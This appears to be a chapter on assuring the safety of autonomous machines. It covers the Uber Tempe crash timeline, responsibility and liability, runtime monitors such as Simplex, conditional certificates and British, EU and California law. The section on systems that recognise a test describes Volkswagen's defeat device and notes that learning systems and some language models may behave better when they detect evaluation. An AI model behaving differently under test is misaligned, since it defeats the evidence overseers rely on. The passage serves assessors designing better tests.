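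For boundary cases like the ambulance, Burton and colleagues recommend reflective equilibrium, a method from moral philosophy. People who know urban driving and the technology, and have no financial stake in the answer, judge what the car should do in particular scenarios. They compare those judgements with their principles and what is technically possible, and revise whichever seems weaker until the whole is coherent. They might allow the robotaxi to enter at walking pace for an ambulance, or decide that it should not operate near a hospital. Burton and colleagues think the method would soon discard far-fetched dilemmas such as the trolley problem, in which a driver must choose whom to kill.

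The concept must now become testable requirements. If the robotaxi is 5 metres long and needs 2 metres of clearance, it must have 7 metres of free lane beyond the junction. If its measurement can be wrong by 1.5 metres, it should enter only when it measures at least 8.5 metres. The space must also still be free when the robotaxi arrives. If crossing takes five seconds, a car turning out of the side road could fill the gap first, so the robotaxi needs a requirement for predicting other vehicles' movements as well as one for measuring distance.

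York separates errors in understanding from errors in deciding. Measuring a distance of 6 metres as 9 would be an error in understanding. To find errors in deciding, analysts assume that the robotaxi has perfect information about the world and ask what it could still do wrong. For example, it might wait for hours behind a van that has broken down.

Engineers then design the components, study how each could fail, and test the result. They also have to plan for conditions outside the model. During a power cut, for example, the traffic signals go dark and a police officer may be directing traffic by hand. SACE has a separate phase for such cases. An empty robotaxi has nobody to hand control back to. If it has not yet entered the junction, stopping at the line would probably be enough, but if it is halfway across when the lights fail, stopping may be the worst choice.

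A driver's single glance has become a page of statements, each of which a reviewer can challenge. The list of scenarios is still the weak point, because the method cannot guarantee that the list is complete. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024), which adapts SACE for trains that exist only as concepts, describes the method as suited to domains that are complex but known, whereas city streets are only partly known. There is also less experience with SACE than with AMLAS. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, December 2025) describes gaps to close before assurance for AI-based autonomous systems matches that for conventional ones.

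### The human monitor in Tempe

Developers often rely on a person to watch the system and intervene in situations its specification doesn't cover. When Uber tested automated cars on public roads, an employee supervised from the driver's seat. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the employee was in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the collision in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

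| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will travel along the next lane |
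| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's path, and plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle fully in the car's path, recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 1 | The operator looks back at the road |
| 0.2 | The suppression ends, an alert sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |
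| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The car detected her from about 350 feet (107 metres), with ample distance to stop. But whenever the software changed its classification of an object, it discarded its record of the object's past positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road. The software also did not assume that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk. It might have predicted such a crossing from her movement, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

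Three design choices then left emergency braking largely to the operator.

- On detecting an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber wanted to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. The operator received no alert when the second began.
- If the car could not avoid a collision within its braking limits after that second, it did not brake hard to soften the impact. It sounded an alert and began to slow gradually.
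- Uber disabled Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while its software was driving. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to choose between commands from two systems.

A rough calculation shows how the first two choices affected the crash. The car was about 22 metres away and travelling at 43 mph when it recognised the emergency. If it had then braked at 7 metres per second squared, the most the software allowed, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 17 mph instead of 39. This ignores the time brakes take to build up force, which Uber's limit on sudden braking would have lengthened considerably. Volvo simulated its own system in 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

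Uber had no formal safety plan, but its design implied the argument that if the software failed to brake, a trained operator would be watching the road and would brake instead. Part of this argument was sound. Operators trained for at least three weeks and practised on a closed course with motorised dummies standing in for pedestrians, including the jaywalkers that the software did not account for. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact.

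Uber lacked evidence that operators stayed attentive. This operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. On the night of the crash, she was looking down at the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and her phone was streaming a television show. Uber had gone from two operators in each car to one in late 2017. Supervisors seldom checked recordings from the operator-facing cameras, yet in less than a year they had caught 18 people breaking the ban on phones. Investigators found no sign that anybody had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

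The NTSB calls such inattention a typical effect of "automation complacency". The alert left only a fifth of a second, too little time for anyone to look up, understand the scene and brake. A safety case that relies on a human monitor therefore needs measurements of how well real operators watch after many uneventful hours, and warnings early enough for them to act on.

Uber later stopped suppressing the brakes, kept Volvo's system switched on, and made its software keep an object's history after reclassifying the object. Uber told investigators that the new software would have started braking for the pedestrian more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). This result is encouraging but limited evidence of safety, because Uber already knew which accident the software had to prevent.

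### Who answers for the harm

The NTSB does not assign blame, but it did name causes. The probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. Contributing factors were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Several parties could be held responsible, but if the same software had been driving an empty car, the NTSB could not have named an operator's inattention as the probable cause.

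Burton and colleagues argue that a person is to blame only if they had relevant control over what happened and understood what they were doing and its likely consequences. Engineers who cannot predict what a learned system will do in a particular street may meet neither condition, and the same may be true of the owner who sent the car there.

Calderonio counts Tigard and Königs among the philosophers who deny that this leaves a gap, and Nyholm among those who think the gap is real but can be closed. Calderonio's start-button argument gives a good reason not to blame the machine, but it is less helpful for deciding which people to blame. Calderonio concedes that it may be too much to hold whoever pressed the button entirely responsible for something they could neither foresee nor control.

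Burton and colleagues themselves acknowledge that ignorance is no excuse if it is negligent, and a better objection starts from this point. Engineers may know that their car handles jaywalkers badly even if they cannot foresee a particular crash. Uber's operators met jaywalkers routinely. Whoever releases such a car controls the release and knows enough about the risk to answer for it. On this view, responsibility mostly moves from the moment of driving to earlier decisions about design, testing and staffing. A gap remains only for harm that careful people could not have anticipated, which is much less than the phrase "responsibility gap" suggests. A safety case helps because it records who accepted which risk, and on what evidence.

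Burton and colleagues explain the separate question of compensation using English law as it stood when they wrote. If an employee drives carelessly at work and injures someone, the employer has to pay even if it did nothing wrong. This is called vicarious liability, and it depends on the employee having committed a legal wrong, which a machine cannot do because it is not a legal person. If the employer replaces the driver with software that drives just as badly, the victim has to prove that the employer was at fault or pursue the manufacturer. The manufacturer may be able to argue that the defect arose after the sale, which is hard to disprove for a system that learns in use.

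Under the law, a company could therefore benefit from replacing an employee with a more dangerous machine. In 2018 Parliament made insurers liable for automated cars, but not for delivery robots or other machines. Burton and colleagues propose treating the machine as if it were an employee solely to make its user compensate victims, which would leave the philosophical dispute unsettled.

### What driving experience can prove

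If engineers cannot list every scenario, they might let the car drive until its record speaks for itself. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far it would have to go. Their benchmark was the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur independently at a rate of *r* per mile, then

probability of no deaths in *n* miles = e^(−*rn*)

To have 95% confidence that the true rate is no worse than the benchmark, the car must drive so far without a death that a car at the benchmark rate would manage it only 5% of the time:

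e^(−*rn*) = 0.05

*n* = −ln(0.05) ÷ *r* = 3.00 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to drive the required distance. A single death during that driving raises the distance to about 435 million miles. The calculation assumes that the cars and conditions stay the same, so a major software update restarts the count unless engineers can argue that the old miles still apply.

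Operating experience can also fail to reveal a specific weakness. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. In the previous 18 months, its fleet had recorded 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. Nothing in that record indicated that the system would have trouble with a pedestrian crossing between junctions.

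Injuries are much more common than deaths, so researchers can compare injury rates sooner. The most useful published evidence comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers its driving with no one behind the wheel up to the end of January 2025 and compares it with human driving in the same places and on similar types of road. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused an injury, set off an airbag or led to a suspected serious injury. The biggest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower (confidence interval 87% to 99%).

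This is strong evidence that Waymo's service injured fewer people on those roads than human drivers would have, although the researchers work for Waymo and the company supplied the mileage. The evidence about deaths is much weaker, because 56.7 million miles would produce only about 0.6 deaths at the national rate, too few for a meaningful comparison. Waymo has driven much further since, which helps, but its record does not carry over to another company's car or to a city with snow. An average also does not show what the car would do behind a van with an ambulance waiting. To assess such cases, an assessor still needs the kind of argument that SACE produces, and the mileage is a good way to check whether that argument left out anything that happens often.

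### What British regulators look for

A new robot has no operating record, so its developers must find out early what evidence regulators will want. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop about this at the University of Manchester on 2 September 2024. Six British regulatory and assurance bodies took part, covering workplace safety, nuclear power, railways, shipping, the environment and aviation.

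The organisers asked what makes an autonomous robot hard to assure, what evidence a safety case should contain, and whether that case should differ from one for a human-operated machine. Each body gave a talk on the first two questions. Smaller groups then discussed all three using four examples: a robot that looks for landslips beside railway lines, one that photographs a radioactive room, a pair that inspects a pier's underwater poles, and a drone that finds and extinguishes fires.

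Participants wanted work on the safety case to start during early design, when changing the robot is still cheap. They expected simulation as well as physical tests, an explicit list of assumptions, and evidence that safety systems work independently of the AI. The nuclear group advised limiting safety claims to the parts of the robot that are autonomous and using proven technology for the rest. The railway group pointed out that people often deal with trespassers better than a robot can. Participants also worried about developers who buy a robot off the shelf and use it for a job outside its original safety limits.

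Participants wanted proof that operators can intervene effectively, but they also wanted safety cases to allow for the absence of human oversight. Both requests are reasonable, since some robots have a supervisor and others do not. The danger is that a developer will cite a supervisor in the safety case but design the job so that nobody could do it, much as Uber did.

The workshop is better evidence of regulators' concerns than of what they would accept, because the participants had no real safety case to judge. Abeywickrama and colleagues kept the answers anonymous and grouped them by theme, so a reader cannot tell whether the nuclear and aviation regulators disagreed.

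### The sense of autonomy that the argument needs

Abeywickrama and colleagues quote two definitions of autonomy. NASA's concerns operating independently of external control, while the other describes a system that makes and carries out a decision "without full, direct human control". The second is closer to what a safety case needs because it focuses on particular decisions. Independence is too general a criterion. For example, Uber's car was under human supervision according to the company's procedures, but it was effectively on its own for five of the last six seconds before the impact.

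Adler and Klaes's definition of an autonomous system requires, among other things, that it depend only partly, or not at all, on an operator to handle critical situations. The Uber car drove itself through ordinary traffic but relied on its operator in an emergency, so it was least autonomous in the most dangerous situations.

The safety argument therefore needs to treat autonomy as authority over decisions and state, for each decision, who holds that authority in practice. Castelfranchi's relational form suits this well. Uber's car was autonomous from its operator in steering and speed, but depended on her for hard braking when a collision was imminent. An assessor reading that description would ask how Uber knew that she would be watching the road.

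## Self-monitoring as evidence of safety

A manufacturer that cannot show that a person will be watching a machine may try to have the machine monitor itself. Unlike a person, a runtime monitor does not get bored or distracted. But if a safety case relies on one, someone has to show that it detects the right problems, that the machine can respond safely, and that faults which disable the machine do not also disable the monitor.

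### The insulin-pump argument

Bellman and colleagues ask whether a certifier should refuse to certify an insulin pump for some environments unless the pump monitors itself. They explicitly do not recommend this for current pumps.

1. A pump will sometimes meet conditions that its designers did not foresee.
2. In some of those conditions, carrying on as designed would endanger the wearer.
3. Switching off would endanger the wearer too.
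4. Something therefore has to recognise, during use, that conditions have become abnormal.
5. The pump is better placed to do this than a remote monitoring centre, because a communication link adds overhead and gives attackers another way in.
6. Once the pump has recognised the problem, it can respond in a way that is safer than either carrying on or switching off.

If all six premises are true in some environment, a pump without self-monitoring carries an avoidable risk there, and a certifier has a reason to refuse it. Bellman and colleagues concede that a system built for fully known conditions will always be better than a general adaptive one, so their argument depends heavily on the first premise.

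Cyber-attacks are the main evidence offered for broader self-monitoring. In 2017 the FDA announced a recall of more than 400,000 implanted pacemakers because an attacker might have been able to change their commands, and in 2019 Medtronic recalled insulin pumps over a similar risk. These recalls show that devices can be in use for some time before anyone deals with a serious hazard. But many dangers to a pump are foreseeable. Any competent hazard analysis includes a blocked tube, for example, and a dedicated alarm can deal with it. The argument for broader self-monitoring therefore applies only to dangers the analysis misses, and nobody knows how many there are.

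Detecting a problem is easier than identifying its cause. Suppose a new medicine makes the pump's glucose sensor read too high. The pump delivers insulin, the reading stays high, and a monitor with a record of the wearer's usual response detects an anomaly. A blocked tube would produce the same pattern. The wearer has had too much insulin if the medicine is the cause and too little if the tube is blocked, so the correct responses are opposite.

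The pump cannot tell the two apart from its own data, but a finger-prick blood test could. This favours the simple design that Bellman and colleagues suggest, in which a monitoring layer looks for unusual patterns and alerts a person. If the wearer sleeps through the alert, the pump might fall back to a low, fixed rate of insulin that a doctor has prescribed. That rate could still be wrong, but it would do less harm than repeated large doses based on a false reading.

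An attack is harder to handle. Bellman and colleagues suggest that a device could respond to abnormal commands by entering a safe mode and reporting them. They also note that medical staff need access to the device in an emergency, and a paramedic's commands might look as abnormal as an attacker's. An attacker who learned the rule could also trigger the safe mode, so the wearer would have to be able to tolerate it for hours.

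The argument shows that leaving out self-monitoring is not automatically the cautious choice, but it does not show that any particular monitor makes a pump safer. The manufacturer would still need evidence of how many problems the monitor detects, how often it raises false alarms, and what happens to wearers during the fallback.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers can make sure that a safe response exists by building it first. In Lui Sha's Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the machine and a much simpler one is ready to take over. Engineers verify the simple controller and the decision module that switches between the two, so the complex controller can be one they cannot verify, such as a neural network. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as another example. The aircraft's main controller is complex and highly optimised, while a secondary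 one, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

Suppose an automated car is approaching a stationary lorry, and its decision module runs ten times a second. Each time, the following happens.

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module calculates the worst position and speed that the car could reach before the next check.
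3. If the simple controller could still stop the car from there, the module passes the command on.
4. If not, the simple controller takes over and brakes.

At 20 metres per second, a car that can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared could travel another 2 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second before the next check. It would then need about 41 metres to stop if it braked at 5 metres per second squared. The complex controller can therefore keep control only while the lorry is more than about 43 metres away, or 45 if the distance measurement can be wrong by 2 metres.

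The module has to act while the car is still well clear of the lorry. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes states that break no safety rule now from states in which the system can keep obeying the rules. A car heading for a wall at 100 mph from two feet away is in the first kind of state but not the second, because it has not hit the wall yet but can no longer avoid hitting it.

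The same distinction applies to the pump. Suppose a wearer's glucose is 8 millimoles per litre, which is no cause for alarm, but 2 units of insulin already delivered have yet to take effect, and each will lower glucose by 2.5. Even if the pump stops at once, glucose will fall to 3, which is dangerously low, because the pump cannot remove the insulin. A decision module would have to block the second unit before the pump delivered it.

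Aviation engineers call designs of this kind "run time assurance", and the main controller can be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system, which needed no information about why the pilot had stopped flying, detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

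A fighter cannot stop in mid-air, so its backup has to bring it to another state it can maintain. Hobbs and colleagues mention circling in a safe place for fixed-wing aircraft and a safe orbit for spacecraft. For the pump, the equivalent might be the prescribed fixed rate, as long as the wearer's glucose is not already falling.

This design helps with assurance because the evidence about the simple controller and the decision module stays valid when the manufacturer changes the complex controller. Engineers do not have to repeat that part of the verification after every update, which could make a predetermined change control plan easier to justify. But Hobbs and colleagues caution that run time assurance adds to confidence in the main controller and does not replace it. The main controller still has to work well, since a car whose backup braked every few minutes would endanger the traffic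 behind it.

Relying on a simple backup controller reduces performance, because the complex controller may act freely only where engineers have shown that the backup can recover, and their proofs often cover much less than the full safe region. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to enlarge the proven region by calculating it for the current context and switching among several backup controllers. Their architecture kept a mobile robot safe both when they deliberately introduced faults and when a controller trained by imitation was driving.

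*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) goes further and does not require engineers to verify the backup controller in advance. The system checks during operation whether the backup's commands are safe, so the backup can be a neural network too. In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though the controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands. An assessor would then have to concentrate on the checks and the aircraft model they rely on.

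Every version of Simplex depends on what the decision module can observe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a monitor can detect a violation only if the system gives it the relevant information. If a car's perception software leaves a pedestrian out of its description of the scene, the decision module can work correctly and still let the car hit her. Simplex therefore works best where a few reliable measurements, such as altitude and speed, are enough to identify the danger.

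### Certificates with conditions

Simplex keeps one machine within limits that engineers have set. When machines from different manufacturers work together, nobody may know in advance what the limits should be. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) discusses a round baler, which a tractor pulls across a field to roll up cut hay. Some balers can control the tractor's speed and steering. The baler's manufacturer knows how to send those commands, but not how safely each make of tractor will carry them out.

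Their solution is the conditional safety certificate, which promises particular safety properties if particular conditions hold.

1. During development, the baler's engineers analyse the hazards of the whole combination, such as a tractor that speeds up unexpectedly.
2. They deal with causes inside the baler by conventional means, and turn causes outside it into demands on the tractor and other equipment.
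3. They prepare several variants, each of which links a set of demands to what the baler can guarantee if the other machines meet them.
4. Safety experts or an authorised body check the argument and evidence for every variant, then issue the certificate.
5. In the field, each machine reports its own guarantees. The baler finds out which variant applies and adjusts its operation to match.

A simple certificate might contain these variants, with invented speeds.

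| What the other equipment guarantees | What the baler may do |
|---|---|
| Safe control of speed and steering, and an accurate scan of the hay | Drive the tractor at up to 15 km/h |
| Safe control of speed only | Set the speed up to 8 km/h while the farmer steers |
| Neither | Leave all the driving to the farmer |

If dust blocks the hay scanner, the first row stops applying and the farmer has to steer. The machines only check which of the safety arguments prepared in advance has true premises at that moment, using simple yes-or-no logic that engineers can verify with established methods. According to Schneider and colleagues, Rushby was one of the first to propose monitoring safety contracts during operation, as a route to "just-in-time certification".

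Conditional certificates do little to address Bellman's first premise, because engineers can write variants only for conditions they have foreseen. If a tractor fails in a way that none of the demands covers, the baler may go on relying on a guarantee that no longer holds. Manufacturers would also have to agree on a common format for guarantees, and Schneider and colleagues regard the lack of one as a significant obstacle.

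Dynamic risk management combines this assessment of a system's abilities with an assessment of the current risk in its situation. The system repeats both assessments in a loop like the one in autonomic computing and adjusts its behaviour to suit. For example, a delivery robot with one weak brake might carry on slowly along an empty path but stop before a school gate at home time. A lorry in a convoy might leave a longer gap when its camera's output becomes uncertain.

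Schneider and colleagues' institute has used Bayesian networks to estimate risk. These networks calculate the probability of an event from related observations, such as the weather, the road layout and the behaviour of other drivers. A system with such an estimate does not always have to assume the worst case. Without one, a robot with a weak brake would have to stop wherever it was, because its designers could not rule out that it was near a school gate.

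Much of the benefit is thus better performance, gained by giving up safety margins that would have protected people if the estimate was wrong. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the system, particularly those that use AI to predict risk, may not meet the standards for safety functions. They therefore rely on a simple, conventional "last layer of defense" for safety. An assessor should probably give the risk estimates little weight as evidence of safety and examine that last layer most closely.

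### Self-certification

Manufacturers use "self-certification" to mean declaring that their own products conform to regulations. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) extends the term to a machine that assesses, during operation, whether it is still within the bounds under which it was certified. Certification rests on assumptions about the machine and its surroundings, and both change. Brakes wear, sensors drift, and an inspection robot moves to a rustier oil rig. Only some of these changes matter, so recalling the machine after each one would be wasteful.

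Their design has a central decision-making program, or "agent", which uses four models. A self model describes the machine's parts and how they should behave. A safety model contains the limits and assumptions from the safety case, a task model lists the work to do, and an interaction model sets out what the machine must report to people. For example, the self model might record that a sensor delivers 20 readings a second. If the rate drops to 10, the agent can infer a fault and use another sensor. Incorrect readings are harder to detect if they arrive at the expected rate.

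Fisher and colleagues illustrate the process with a drone that must report its flight status at least once a second. In its self model, the antenna works if and only if the drone can both send and receive.

1. The drone's health monitoring detects damage to the antenna, and the agent records that the antenna is not working.
2. A runtime monitor infers that the drone can no longer send its status, and informs the agent that it has broken a safety requirement.
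3. The agent looks for a remedy. It may find that the antenna can still send, or that the drone can continue safely by some other means. If nothing works, it makes an emergency landing.

The inference in the second step is too strong. In the self model, a broken antenna means that sending or receiving has failed, so the agent may have lost only the ability to receive. The mistake is on the cautious side and the agent can correct it in the third step, but it shows how easily an error can enter even a two-line model. Fisher and colleagues expect engineers to write the first monitors by hand, because safety cases are long and informal, which makes it hard for software to extract requirements from them.

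The agent is the part of the design that engineers can verify most thoroughly. Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, two of the researchers, had already worked on agents with explicit beliefs and reasons for their choices. A model checker, which examines every state a model can reach, can confirm that the agent always chooses a safe action, whichever of the drone's parts fail and whenever they fail. This would be much harder with a large neural network, which has no written reasons to examine.

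Such a proof covers the agent's choices but not the truth of its beliefs. A model checker could have verified the Cruise robotaxi's response to a side collision, even though the robotaxi wrongly inferred that it had been in one.

The name "self-certification" is also misleading. In the architecture Fisher and colleagues propose, the machine monitors whether the conditions of an existing certificate still hold. This is useful, but more limited than re-certifying itself after it leaves its bounds, which they do not expect it to do. They do not report a trial of the architecture, so how well it would work on a real drone remains unknown.

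### Three guarantees and a regress

Engineers could give three kinds of guarantee for a self-aware system, according to Bellman and colleagues, who take them from an earlier paper. Here is how they might apply to the pump.

- Fault handling: engineers list the failures that could seriously harm the wearer, and show that the pump either prevents each one or detects it, locates it and recovers. The list includes bad decisions by working software as well as broken parts.
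- Self-protection: the pump can put itself into a safe condition when something unexpected happens, as spacecraft do.
- Minimum performance: the pump always keeps enough battery charge, computing power and insulin for its essential job, whatever else it is doing.

The guarantees can conflict. Ignoring all outside commands might best protect a pump under attack, but the pump may need one of those commands to deliver a meal dose. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance which guarantee takes priority.

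What a self-aware pump can guarantee depends on how self-aware it is at that moment. With a good record of the wearer's responses, it might guarantee to detect a blocked tube within two hours, but not if an illness has made the record unreliable. Bellman and colleagues conclude that the system must verify its own level of self-awareness and link each level to suitable guarantees. That requires meta-self-awareness, which also has to be verified. They leave open whether a designer can define meta-self-awareness in advance if the system's abilities change with experience.

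Adding more layers of self-knowledge cannot end this regress, because an assessor can ask the same question about the top layer. The regress has to end in something that people have checked from outside. One way to do this is to isolate critical tasks from the self-aware parts of a system, as Bellman and colleagues recommend, so that engineers can give the same guarantees for those tasks as in a conventional design. In the pump, a separate circuit could enforce a maximum dose regardless of the rest of the pump's self-assessment. The circuit needs no self-awareness, and engineers can test it on a bench.

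Engineers can also test the pump's self-monitoring directly. They might block tubes, loosen sensors and supply false readings with no advance signal to the software, then count how often the pump correctly reports that it cannot meet its guarantee. This would provide evidence about the faults they tried, but the result would gradually become less useful if the pump kept learning.

### Failures that disable the monitor

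A monitor that does well in tests may still fail when the wearer needs it, because the same event can disable both the monitor and the system it watches. Suppose, for illustration, that a pump's main system fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and that an independent monitor misses 1% of those failures. The rate of dangerous failures that nothing catches is

0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per hour

or one in a million hours. For a wearer who uses the pump day and night, the monitor has reduced the danger from one such failure in about 14 months to one in about 114 years.

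Now suppose that 10% of the main system's failures also disable the monitor. The monitor misses all of these, and still misses 1% of the remaining 90%:

0.0001 × (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.0000109 per hour

The rate is about eleven times higher, at about one uncaught failure every ten and a half years. The next table shows the effect different improvements would have.

| Failures that also disable the monitor | Share of the rest that it misses | Uncaught failures per million hours |
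|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1% | 10.9 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 10.1 |
| 1% | 1% | 2.0 |

Separating the monitor properly from the main system removes more than four-fifths of the danger, whereas making it ten times better at catching failures the two don't share hardly helps. A manufacturer who reports only that the monitor catches 99% of faults in bench tests therefore leaves out the most important number, the rate of shared failures. That rate is hard to measure because shared failures are rare and testing the monitor by itself will not reveal them.

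Shared failures can come from ordinary hardware and software. If the pump and its monitor use the same battery, a flat battery stops both. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects a system only from faults in the complex controller. An operating system crash can also stop the simple controller or the decision module. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that moves both to a separate chip. It also extends Simplex to cover attacks, so the decision module checks for signs of malicious software in the main computer as well as for danger in the physical system.

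Separate hardware does not help if both parts contain the same mistake. According to *GURU* (2026), the dominant concern of this kind in nuclear control systems is a software fault that every identical copy shares, and the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that conventional redundancy remains vulnerable to correlated faults, which are common in learned components. For example, two neural networks trained on the same photographs may both miss a person in a dark coat. Pairing either network with a laser sensor that uses conventional software would be better, because the sensor is less likely to fail for the same reason.

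Even different designs can share a wrong requirement. If the specification omits medicines that distort glucose readings, two teams can build different controllers that both act on a false reading. To judge how independent a monitor is, an assessor should therefore trace its sensors, power supply, software, training data and requirements back to their sources, and look for any that it shares with the main system.

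### Systems that recognise a test

Tests are good evidence only if a machine behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Volkswagen deliberately built diesel cars that behaved differently during tests. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars' software used signals such as steering-wheel position, speed and air pressure to detect an official emissions test. The software ran the emission controls in full during the test but made them less effective on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

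By the computational definition, this software had a little self-awareness, since it obtained knowledge of its situation and used it. The deception worked because that knowledge was accurate. Software can also have honest reasons to recognise a test. On some test stands, only two of a car's wheels turn, and stability control might wrongly detect a skid unless the car has a test mode. An assessor therefore needs to know everything that changes in that mode.

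A learning system could behave differently under test without anyone intending it. Suppose a warehouse robot learns by trial and error, and loses points for passing too close to people only in the bay where its developers have installed tracking cameras. It may learn to keep its distance only in that bay, and a test there would miss its unsafe behaviour elsewhere. Some large language models can also distinguish evaluations from ordinary use, so if a robot plans with such a model, its good behaviour in a test kitchen may be weak evidence of how it will behave in a real one.

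Assessors can make tests harder to recognise by varying them and running them unannounced in ordinary surroundings. They can also compare test results with records from normal use, although a machine's own records are poor evidence if the suspect software writes them. Researchers uncovered Volkswagen's high emissions by driving cars on public roads with their own instruments attached.

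## The terms in law and in product names

A manufacturer can legally avoid a duty if its machine falls outside the definition in the law. Lawmakers in Britain, the European Union and California all regulate machines they call "autonomous", but they define the word differently and attach different duties to it.

### Three definitions and the duties they trigger

Under section 1 of Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment, rather than an individual, controls its motion and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". A car that steers itself perfectly is therefore not travelling autonomously while somebody watches the road, ready to take the wheel.

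The government may authorise a vehicle for automated use if its designers intend it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally in particular places and circumstances. Ministers must set out principles for judging whether a vehicle is acceptably safe, with the aim that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", an organisation with general responsibility for making sure that the vehicle still meets the conditions for authorisation. For journeys with nobody in charge inside the vehicle, ministers can also license operators, who would be responsible for detecting and responding to problems on the way. These roles deal with part of the responsibility gap that Burton and colleagues describe, because those who take them on accept responsibility for the vehicle in advance.

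The Act is stricter about handovers than the SAE levels are. At SAE Level 3, the manufacturer may rely on the user to take over. If a British authorisation requires a vehicle to be able to ask its user to take control, the vehicle must also deal safely with a user who doesn't respond.

These provisions were not yet in force when the law firm SHMA reviewed them in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, and the official text still marked them as prospective at the end of May 2026. The government cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until a statement of safety principles has taken effect.

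The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, covers machines such as factory robots and construction equipment. It defines "autonomous mobile machinery" as mobile machinery with an autonomous mode, in which all its essential safety functions are ensured "without permanent interaction of an operator". The resulting duties fall on the manufacturer and mostly concern design:

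- The machine must work in an enclosed and protected zone, detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby, or do both if the risk assessment calls for it.
- Where relevant, it must have a supervisory function, which sends information and alerts to a remote supervisor. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state.
- The machine must be unable to operate when its supervisory function is not active.
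- Its control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor gives orders.

The Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006.

California defines an autonomous vehicle by what it can do. The state's Vehicle Code, reproduced in Legalfina's *Section § 38750*, defines autonomous technology as technology that can drive a vehicle "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". An autonomous vehicle is one equipped with such technology at SAE Level 3, 4 or 5. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adds in its current regulations, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, that the vehicle needs this capability only within its operational design domain.

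In California, the main duty is to get permission before the vehicle drives itself on a public road. The California DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) that it had adopted the current regulations on 28 April 2026. They allowed heavy autonomous vehicles in the state for the first time and tightened the requirements for permits, safety cases and reporting for all manufacturers, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

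The DMV defines a safety case much as safety engineers do. The manufacturer must describe its evidence on malfunctions, AI safety and cybersecurity. If it uses remote assistants, it must also state the average and maximum communication delay between them and the vehicle, and explain how it tested that the service can tolerate those delays. Since 1 July 2026, manufacturers of driverless vehicles have had to monitor each vehicle's status continuously and answer emergency services' calls within 30 seconds.

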